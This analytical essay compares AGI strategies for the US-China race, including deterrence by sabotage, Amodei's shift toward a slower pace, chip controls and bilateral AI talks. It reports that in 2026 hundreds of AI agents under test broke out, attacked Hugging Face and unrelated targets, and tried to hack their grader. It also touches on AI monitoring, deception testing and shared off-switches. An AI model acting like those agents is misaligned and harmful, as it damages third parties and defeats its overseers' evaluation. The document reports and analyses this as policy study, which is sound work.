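Before China's first nuclear test, the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered destroying its nuclear facilities, which is a precedent for attacking a great power's AGI project. American satellites showed China preparing the test, the United States had the means to attack, and China couldn't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Johnson's advisers still judged the risks too great. In September 1964 they decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the next month. A Chinese bomb was less frightening than a rival's superintelligence would be, because it couldn't disarm the United States, but the case suggests that better intelligence about a rival's program might not be enough to make a government strike.

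Milder interference has been easier to tolerate. The United States already uses export controls on chips to slow China's AI development, which Abecassis treats as an exception to the general absence of such measures. When Washington tightened the controls in December 2024, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. Both governments knew who had acted and why, and neither resorted to violence. But the controls didn't persuade Chinese companies to give up on AGI.

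American policy advice seems to be moving away from deliberate vulnerability. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes data centres as increasingly valuable targets for physical attack and urges Congress to fix their most serious weaknesses. MAIM requires only that data centres stay exposed to sabotage by a great power, so it is compatible with protecting them against criminals or terrorists. But fences, backup power and better network security would help against great powers too, so Washington could weaken China's ability to sabotage American projects without deciding to.

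Mazarr judged in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed that the United States was ahead and could stay there. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts did not think a decisive defeat was approaching. As long as these views hold, Beijing has little reason to risk a serious attack on American laboratories, and Washington has little reason to slow down for fear of one.

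## Dario Amodei: from a democratic lead to a slower pace

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with most American officials that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI, but his advice about how to use that lead has changed. In October 2024 he wanted democracies to use it to gain military superiority, and in September 2026 he wanted American companies to give up some of it to develop AI more slowly.

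Amodei started out as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed. Unlike Aschenbrenner or Hendrycks, he runs one of the companies that would have to slow down.

### The entente

Amodei described his 2024 strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about what could go right with AI. He thought systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields might arrive as early as 2026, and he expected them to transform medicine. But he saw no reason they would naturally favour democracy, since they would also be good at propaganda and surveillance. He therefore thought democracies would have to secure their advantage deliberately.

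Amodei described an entente strategy in which a coalition of democracies would protect its chip supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines away from its adversaries. The coalition would aim for "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" and use it to build military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Adversaries would end up isolated and facing a stronger opponent, and would eventually be better off accepting the same offer.

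Aschenbrenner had published a similar plan four months earlier. Both men wanted to deny China chips and expected it to settle for a share of the benefits once it couldn't catch up. Aschenbrenner would offer China this deal when the United States was clearly winning, while Amodei's coalition would first win over other countries. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of the research, whereas Amodei wanted private companies to work closely with governments. In 2024 Amodei gave no figure for the lead and, unlike Aschenbrenner, didn't propose using any of it to work on safety.

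Amodei compared his offer to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. That precedent is mixed, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that used American heavy water, and the programme never persuaded the Soviet Union to stop competing.

### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied within days with *The Hopium Wars* (2024) ("hopium" is slang for unjustified optimism). He argued that the entente strategy was against American interests whatever one thought of China. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark called the race to AGI a suicide race. He thought researchers were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so both countries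 would lose if either one finished.

He wanted countries to build "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable systems made for particular purposes. The United States and China would each set safety standards to stop their own companies from building anything uncontrollable. Neither would need to trust the other, because each would be protecting itself.

Tegmark's conclusion depends on how likely the winner is to lose control. A democratic lead is worthless if loss of control is almost certain, but if the chance is 10 per cent, a government that fears Chinese dominance may still prefer to race, as in Katzke and Futerman's example. Tegmark also assumed, optimistically, that Beijing and Washington would both recognise the danger in time and regulate their companies in response.

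Amodei doesn't seem to have answered him directly. A supporter of racing could reply that a developer can test an AGI in a sealed laboratory before releasing it, and that any evidence of danger would help governments decide on treaties and red lines. But that works only if the laboratory stays sealed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out and attacked another company, and the incident later became one of Amodei's reasons for caution.

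Tegmark has since written that people in AI safety are splitting into two camps. He says one camp believes that superintelligence is inevitable, so its own company or country should be the one to build it. Amodei's 2024 strategy fits that description fairly well.

### Chips, and time to spend

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made export controls on chips "even more existentially important", rather than showing that they had failed. He estimated that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months old, at a cost roughly in line with the normal fall in prices. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, and a temporary lead might become permanent because AI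 could help to build better AI.

A year later Amodei connected the lead to safety. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's risks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned of a "real danger" of damage to civilization. He still thought stopping or greatly slowing AI was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. But he suggested democracies could hold those countries back for a few years by denying them chips, and use the time to build AI more carefully. This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of a healthy lead.

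He had also become more worried about power at home. According to The Decoder, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents. Aschenbrenner had mostly trusted American institutions to ensure this.

Anthropic wrote about the race with China again in a May 2026 paper, which described two possible versions of 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead. In the other, the Chinese Communist Party is competitive near the frontier because Washington has loosened its chip controls or failed to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic hoped that such a lead would prevent a destabilizing neck-and-neck race.

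In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and chip controls were not enough. He called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models and, as The Decoder reported, for a democratic coalition that would share supply chains and shut its adversaries out of them. The same month, Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause in AI development. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* (2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave a pause "zero chance", saying that Elon Musk would never slow down.

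### The case for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asked companies to improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons for changing his mind was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors.

The other was the attack in July. OpenAI was testing a group of agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, when nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei compared them to a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers,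 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is his own judgement, and he doesn't show how he reached it.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause. Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He doesn't want companies to stop training models, but he believes that "an extra year or two" of this research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

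His plan has three steps, which he doesn't think companies and governments need to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company would give outside experts the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. He mentions METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
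2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Since antitrust law may forbid competitors to make such a deal, they would need the government's permission.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify them.

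Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. They matter for the rest of the plan because nobody can tell from outside how fast a company's AI is improving itself. But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in December 2026, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the companies hadn't given evaluators all the access they had promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. If American companies hesitate to let in American evaluators, they would probably be much more reluctant to let in Chinese inspectors.

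The plan for China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which Washington and Moscow capped their missile numbers. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a columnist for The New Indian Express raised the monitoring problem that MAIM also faces, pointing out that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because governments couldn't detect them from a distance. Embedded evaluators might solve the problem, but only if Beijing also let them into Chinese laboratories.

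### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. In a passage quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, he writes that if they slow down more than that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Those projects would then either risk losing control of AI themselves or succeed and be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

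This limit is hard to reconcile with the one or two extra years he asks for, because the measured lead is about seven months. The rest of the time would have to come from a wider lead or from Chinese restraint, and Amodei asks for both. He wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better security at American companies, and a crackdown on unauthorized distillation (training a model on the output of someone else's).

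The actual limit may be longer than seven months, because a country that is catching up by learning from American models may slow down when progress on those models slows. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the United States has a larger lead than Amodei allows if the question is whether China would push the frontier forward by itself. The congressional finding that much Chinese progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models supports him. But Chinese companies might have more reason to do original research if there were less to copy.

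The columnist in The New Indian Express doubts that chip controls would make China slow down. He uses the model by Roussel and colleagues to argue that a laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting its chip supply doesn't have this effect.

The model's numbers support both him and Amodei. In its example, the laggard wins 12 per cent of the time if both countries pause and 38 per cent if it races alone. Suppose chip controls widened the gap until the laggard would win only 2 per cent of the time if both paused. If racing alone multiplied its odds by the same factor as before, it would win about 8 per cent of the time, so it would probably race even though it would usually lose. Chip controls could therefore make an American slowdown safer without persuading China to join it.

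The model leaves out sabotage, which Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, considers the main danger of a wide lead. He agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues. But if the American lead became overwhelming, Chinese leaders might think they were running out of time to act, and might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same argument against a bid for dominance. Amodei's plan to widen the lead while slowing down may provoke China less than a race would, if China believes in the slowdown. China would have little reason to believe in it if Washington were tightening chip controls at the same time.

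Bauschard also complains that Amodei never explains what it means to lead in AI, or how a better model would make an army stronger. Like Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison, Amodei's argument leaves out the factories needed to build the drones, and China is very strong in manufacturing.

### How others responded

The heads of rival companies were mostly supportive. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to slow down and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Musk, whom Giansiracusa had thought incapable of slowing down, posted "Dario is right". Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI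 Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, since Meta had already chosen to hold back a model.

President Trump rejected the idea within days. He called the fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Elliot Leavy agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). But later that month the White House published a voluntary accord with AI companies. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Trump seems to have been more willing to accept outside checks on companies than to accept a slower race.

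The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also attacked the proposal, claiming, as Romero quotes it, that Amodei wanted to "curb" China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. Chinese readers had some reason to think so, since he asked China to cooperate and, in the same essay, asked Washington to cut off China's access to chips. Shultz accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. He objected that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers are careless about losing control, and that "carefully preventing" is a generous description of how American companies handle the same risk.

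### Anthropic's interest

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The standard answer among economists is George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Anthropic has much to gain from an agreed slowdown, which tends to preserve companies' current positions. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing down. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

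His earlier position suited Anthropic too. Rapid scaling by democracies meant more business for American AI developers, and chip controls weakened their Chinese competitors. The company also had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Amodei has therefore had a commercial interest both in speeding up and in slowing down, and we can't tell from either whether his arguments are right.

Amodei's proposals differ in how much they would burden Anthropic. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would burden it very little, and Shultz considers distillation a commercial complaint that Amodei presents as a national security threat. Embedded evaluators would be a real burden on any company with secrets. Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the new rules, and he would leave states free to pass stricter ones. A company that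 only wanted to use regulation against its competitors would probably ask for the opposite. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself, and Amodei raises much the same objection to self-regulation.

### The talks with Beijing

Two weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments announced a dialogue on AI. The governments had little to build on beyond a May 2024 meeting in Geneva, where officials discussed military uses of AI, and the years of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts that preceded it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, had urged the two leaders to resume such talks in May.

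The two governments described the result in almost the same words, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. Each said that officials would exchange views on risks and benefits, and that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting incidents. But the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name doesn't mean the talks are about machines vastly smarter than people. He claimed that Xi seemed to like the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported.

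Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would meet for the dialogue by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience that month that it had begun. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said they were still establishing the incident channel. By December 2026 neither government appears to have published the results of a November meeting.

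The channel could still be useful. If a runaway American agent shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick call might persuade Beijing that this wasn't an attack. That would ease the attribution problem that critics raise about MAIM, though a government could also use the channel to pass off deliberate sabotage as an accident. Policy analyst Paul Triolo explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allowed. China was close enough behind to believe it could catch up, which made cooperation harder.

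None of this limits what either country may build. It roughly corresponds to the information sharing that would come before any of Amodei's levels of agreement. In the November essay, he welcomed the channel but still wanted Washington to maintain export controls.

### Old premises and new evidence

Much of Amodei's thinking has stayed the same. In 2024 he thought that democracies had to stay ahead of authoritarian states, mainly by denying them chips, and he still thought so in November 2026. He objected to a pause in 2023 on the grounds that researchers couldn't have used the time. That reasoning supports a slowdown once models are capable enough to study but not yet too dangerous to contain. His call for a slower pace is partly the same argument applied later, and his January 2026 essay had already proposed using a lead to be more cautious.

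The evidence about control is new: the attack on Hugging Face showed that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had set them, and Amodei reports milder incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The evidence that AI research is speeding itself up is harder to judge, because much of it comes from the companies doing the research. Together, these seem to have raised his estimate of how soon people could lose control. Neither bears on how dangerous a Chinese lead would be, which may explain why he hasn't changed that part of his position.

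One of his premises seems to have changed. In January he saw room to slow the pace only slightly, but in September he thought companies and governments might agree on something more substantial. His November essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully automatic self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Whether his greater optimism was justified will depend on whether the rivals who endorsed his first essay support such a law when it would bind them.

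In the same essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people couldn't build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes they can, or how he would find out that he was wrong. An agreement that bound China would remove only the worry about authoritarian states. Amodei's ladder of agreements with Beijing ends in a full pause, but he hasn't said whether he would want one even if Beijing signed.

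## Why similar fears lead to different strategies

Amodei thinks people can build powerful AI safely, while Scher and colleagues want a halt because they think nobody knows how to do that. The table compares five proposals on the questions that divide them, with Amodei's position as of late 2026.

| | Aschenbrenner | The commission | Hendrycks and colleagues | Amodei | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
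| Would people lose control? | Avoidable, but not in a close race | Not discussed | Yes by default, in a full-speed recursion | Avoidable with more time | Nobody is on course to prevent it |
| Can the US keep a lead? | Yes, about two years, with secure laboratories | Only if it hurries | It can't count on one | Yes, with chip controls | A pause alone would end it in about six months |
| Would rivals attack? | They will be tempted until the leader pulls away | Not discussed | Yes, before the project is finished | He worries more about theft and copying | A coalition should, as a last resort |
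| Should laboratories be secure against China? | Yes, urgently | Not discussed | No, only against terrorists and criminals | Much more secure than now | Inspectors should have access |
| What is the worst outcome? | New weapons, war or permanent dictatorship | China getting AGI first | Human extinction | Loss of control or autocratic dominance | Human extinction |
| When should the US make a deal? | Once it is clearly winning | Not discussed | Understandings now, joint development much later | Now, as far as each side can verify | Now, before anyone builds superintelligence |

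The commission does not address loss of control or sabotage, which helps to explain its advice. A government that ignores both risks has little reason to do anything except hurry.

### How likely people are to lose control

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks recommend nearly the same safeguards. Both would cut the AI systems off from the outside world, use other AI systems to monitor them, and test them for deception. They disagree about what the safeguards can achieve. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can solve alignment in stages, with each trustworthy system helping to make its successor trustworthy. Hendrycks and colleagues call controlling a recursion a "wicked problem", planners' term for a problem that is never finally solved because every attempt changes it. The AIs would keep changing, so the safeguards would have to change too.

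The value of a lead depends on whether the safety problem can be solved once or needs continuing supervision. If Aschenbrenner is right that it can be solved, a country two years ahead might do so before its rival catches up. If Hendrycks is right, that country gets only two years of supervision before the rival catches up, and recursive self-improvement still needs supervising afterwards. Thorough human review would also slow the AI systems to roughly human speed, which would use up the lead faster.

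Still, "solvable" and "default" conflict less than they seem to, because Hendrycks is warning about a recursion run at full speed, which Aschenbrenner doesn't want either. The two would probably agree about the dangers of a close race. They disagree about whether any country could get far enough ahead to avoid one, and whether it would then slow down.

Governments that agree on how dangerous AI is can still choose different strategies. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. A government that accepted his figure could still choose either a treaty or a race, depending on what it expected China to do.

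### Whether a lead can last and what it would be worth

Aschenbrenner's strategy depends on the United States gaining a lead long enough to disarm China. Hendrycks's case for deterrence assumes much less, only that China might sabotage an American project if it feared being disarmed.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a strategic monopoly. A country with subnuclear dominance might have a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Only a strategic monopoly removes that threat. A country might therefore gain a great deal from leading in AI and still be unable to dictate terms. In that case, a deal that depends on China having no alternative would fail.

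The competitiveness chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* gives a precedent for the objection that a laboratory lead isn't yet a military one. Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany made better use of tanks at the start of the Second. If China could likewise put inventions to use faster, that would weaken Aschenbrenner's case for racing. It would also weaken the case for sabotage. MAIM works best if a lead frightens rivals enough that they would attack and an attack would end the lead, but China would have less to fear from being a few months behind in the laboratory.

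### When rivals would attack

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both expect rivals to be tempted to attack, but only Aschenbrenner thinks the United States could offer a deal first. They disagree largely about when Beijing would realise what was happening and how much it would then risk.

The historical precedents that Hendrycks and colleagues cite support MAIM less than they seem to. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the stronger side was thinking of attacking the weaker one, whereas MAIM requires the weaker side to attack a leader that already has nuclear weapons.

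Japan did something similar in 1941, when it attacked the United States partly because an oil embargo was weakening its position every month. But the United States had no nuclear weapons then. The Soviet Union is a closer precedent, because it faced an American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. It spied on the American project and built its own bomb instead of attacking or accepting the terms Baruch offered. If China did the same, there would be two superintelligence projects a few months apart, rather than Aschenbrenner's deal or Hendrycks's standoff.

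Taiwan complicates both plans. *Situational Awareness* notes that some forecasts put both AGI and China's readiness to invade Taiwan at about 2027, and compares the island to Berlin in 1960 if Berlin had held most of the world's uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues think an invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI. China could therefore cripple American AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, and no agreed red line would prevent it. The two strategies lead to similar advice here. Aschenbrenner wants the computing clusters built in the United States, and Hendrycks wants the chips made there too.

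### Whom the laboratories should keep out

The two sides disagree about security because they disagree about the lead, but also because they worry about different people getting the models. Hendrycks and colleagues think publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than a superpower stealing it. A model can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded it, and terrorists are much more likely than China to use it to make a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that companies claim to have hidden backdoors in their model weights, whether or not they have, so that a thief would hesitate to use them.

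The two camps could work together for years. Aschenbrenner's security standard is only about one level above Hendrycks's on Google DeepMind's scale, so both require the same first steps. They would stop cooperating when the government began dismissing foreign researchers or moving staff to isolated sites.

### Whether a rival's victory is worse than a catastrophe

Senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026 that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes him and Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, who said that American officials think AI is risky but put technological competition first when they think about China.

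To be consistent, a government would need to decide roughly how bad permanent Chinese domination would be compared with extinction. If it thought domination was half as bad, it should accept up to five more percentage points of extinction risk to remove ten points of domination risk, but at most one point if it thought domination was a tenth as bad. None of the proposals gives such a figure, but Aschenbrenner evidently considers domination worse, relative to extinction, than Scher and colleagues do.

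Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks differ less on this premise. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a state with sole control of superintelligence could maintain an "unshakable totalitarian regime". But they argue that the United States can prevent a Chinese victory by sabotage, and so doesn't have to choose between losing and gambling on a race. If critics are right that sabotage would only delay a Chinese project, the United States would face that choice after all, and Hendrycks would have to say which outcome he thinks is worse.

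### Agreements before anyone wins

Aschenbrenner expects that governments alarmed enough to want a treaty will also be tempted to race, and events in 2026 give his view some support. In June, Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" of AI. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication. The *Qiushi* article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

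But Beijing may reject a slowdown for a different reason than Aschenbrenner gives. Leia Wang told CBS News that Chinese leaders see the idea as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Such suspicion of American motives doesn't necessarily mean that China plans to break out, and visible American restraint might reduce it. jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese AI companies have started to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If the government thinks likewise, Aschenbrenner's argument about two fully alarmed governments hasn't been tested.

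The day after he met Xi in Shenzhen that month, Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails". Bessent said they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's own account of the meeting adds little. The two countries can evidently reach some understanding before either has won, but so far they haven't agreed to anything that would require either to give up a lead.

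The proposals for cooperation differ mainly in when the deal comes and what would make both sides keep it:

| Form of cooperation | Proposed by | When | What enforces it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deal after victory | Aschenbrenner | When the US is clearly winning | American military power | China strikes first, or doesn't trust the offer |
| Restraint under threat of sabotage | Hendrycks and colleagues | Before anyone starts a recursion | Each side's ability to disable the other's projects | The threat fails, or a mistake starts a war |
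| An international halt | Scher and colleagues | As soon as possible | Inspections, sanctions and finally force | Someone hides research or chips |
| Negotiated pacing | Amodei | In steps, as verification improves | Monitoring, with an American lead in reserve | China sees the plan as a way to hold it back |

Aschenbrenner's deal needs the least verification of American conduct. The United States would enforce it on everyone else, and China would have no remedy if the United States broke the deal. MAIM gives both sides a remedy, but it is violent. An international halt relies first on inspection, but if China or the United States violated it, the other would eventually have to choose between sabotage and doing nothing, as under MAIM.

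Some versions of MAIM would be hard to distinguish from a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "joint off-switches" that would let several countries together shut a project down. They don't explain the mechanism in detail, but elsewhere they propose that AI chips should need regular cryptographic permission to keep running. If each chip needed permission from both Washington and Beijing, either could stop a recursion without hacking anything. Companies and armies would object to a foreign government being able to shut down their computers, so the two governments would probably limit the switch to the largest training sites.

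Cooperation could also start with openness and leave enforcement for later. Lawfare interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, about *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence that he co-wrote. Under the plan, the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about AI research, so that neither races out of fear of what the other is hiding. Openness would give each government earlier warning of a breakout, but the governments would still need sanctions, sabotage or a switch to stop one.

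### Changing one premise at a time

If Aschenbrenner accepted that the American lead would stay at seven months, he would need another route to safety. The nearest alternative is Amodei's plan, which requires Chinese restraint as well as a wider lead. If he thought China would strike early, he would have to make his offer early too, which would bring his position close to Hendrycks's. If he decided that alignment had no final solution, two years would be too short, and the case for a much longer halt would be stronger.

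Hendrycks's strategy would fail if sabotage stopped working, for instance because developers could train superintelligence cheaply at secret sites. He would probably favour a treaty if inspectors could still find those sites. If they couldn't, he has no obvious fallback, since he thinks states will break any treaty without force behind it. He would almost agree with the White House if AI improved too slowly for recursive self-improvement to produce a dangerous lead. He would then have little need for deterrence between great powers, and his remaining advice would be to make chips and drones at home, adopt AI widely and keep it from terrorists.

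Scher and colleagues could drop the halt if researchers showed they could reliably control superintelligence. They would then face the problem Aschenbrenner starts with, which is who gets to use it.

A rough calculation shows how far a supporter of racing would have to move. Let the outcome be worth 0 if nobody builds superintelligence, 20 if the United States builds and controls it, −50 if China does, and −100 if people lose control of it. The supporter starts with three beliefs:

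- Whoever builds superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of losing control.
- The United States has an 80 per cent chance of getting there first if it races.
- An agreement to hold back has a 30 per cent chance of holding. If it fails, China builds superintelligence.

Racing is then worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50) − 0.1 × 100, or −4.6. An agreement is worth 0.7 × (−0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100), or −38.5, so racing is much less bad.

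| Belief changed, with the others fixed | Starting value | Where an agreement becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control | 10% | Above 58% |
| Chance that the US wins the race | 80% | Below 26% |
| Chance that an agreement holds | 30% | Above 92% |
| Value of a Chinese victory | −50 | Never, even at 0 |

The last row may look strange, but it arises because an agreement that usually fails leaves China running the same risk of losing control while the United States gives up its own chance of winning. Someone with these beliefs can support racing without hating the Chinese government.

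No single argument is likely to persuade this person, but two moderate ones together could. If the chance of losing control were 30 per cent and an agreement had a 70 per cent chance of holding, racing would be worth −25.8 and an agreement −19.5. Either change alone would leave racing ahead. This may be one reason warnings about extinction so often fail to persuade people who distrust Beijing, and promises of better inspections fail to persuade people who think AI is safe. In 2026 Amodei became more worried about control and more hopeful about agreements, and he asked for a slower pace.

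The calculation favours racing by assuming that a hurried project carries the same 10 per cent risk as a careful one. But it is also biased against racing, because it assumes that every failure to win means a Chinese victory, when sabotage might leave nobody with superintelligence.

### Audience, profession and interest

The strategies may also differ because they were written for different people. Aschenbrenner complained that people in San Francisco who talk about AGI ignore national security. Hendrycks wanted officials to adopt his strategy. He told Frazier and colleagues that he expected AI to become a much bigger public issue in 2025 and wanted to have "something lying around" when leaders asked what to do. Within two weeks of publication he was explaining the paper to officials in Washington, including in the Eisenhower building, part of the White House complex.

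The paper suits that audience. Hendrycks and colleagues say one of their aims is to keep the Western world "at the forefront". They sort AI policies into low, medium and high control, and recommend the medium option every time. They put both a pause and an American Manhattan Project under high control, although people who support one usually oppose the other. This sorting makes deterrence look moderate, even though the strategy includes sabotage between nuclear powers. The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, also presented the proposal as a way "to ensure U.S. leadership".

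The intended audience probably explains the presentation better than the recommendations. An author who only wanted to please Washington would hardly have advised it to leave its best laboratories exposed to Chinese spies.

Profession doesn't explain much by itself. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both left OpenAI in 2024 worried about superintelligence, but Aschenbrenner wants an American victory and Kokotajlo wants openness with China. Still, an author's job may affect who he thinks can change course. Amodei runs an AI company and believes companies can agree to slow down if the government lets them. Hendrycks thinks competition largely determines what companies will do. He told Frazier and colleagues that they spend more than 90 per cent of their effort on raising money for more computing power, and that public pressure might get them to spend 1 per cent more on safety. He advised campaigners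 to pressure governments instead.

Hendrycks wasn't independent of the industry either. ChinaTalk's *Is there a stable state the US and China can hope for* introduced him as an adviser to xAI and to Scale AI, the company his co-author Wang ran. Scale AI had defence contracts and would gain from wider military use of AI, which the paper recommends. Schmidt had invested in Anthropic and founded a company that develops military drones, and the paper calls for more drone manufacturing. These interests don't make the advice wrong, and deterrence would hurt AI companies if it led to attacks on their data centres. But the three authors had more to gain from the competitiveness chapter than from the rest of the paper.

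### Wang and the war he wanted to win

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). Six weeks later he co-authored a paper that proposed replacing "winning the race to superintelligence" with deterrence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* and Scale AI's *Win the AI War*, the letter behind the advertisement, are easier to reconcile than the slogans suggest. The letter doesn't mention superintelligence. In it, Wang asked Trump to outspend China on putting AI to use, review rules that affect the AI workforce, prepare all federal agencies to use AI by 2027, supply cheap electricity and develop tests for advanced models. Nearly all of these proposals would fit in the competitiveness chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

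Wang also had a commercial reason for some of his proposals. He complained that the government spent about 90 per cent of its AI money on algorithms, whereas leading companies spent about 60 per cent on computing, 30 per cent on data and 10 per cent on algorithms. He wanted the government to copy the companies, which would mean spending a larger share on data, and his own company sold data.

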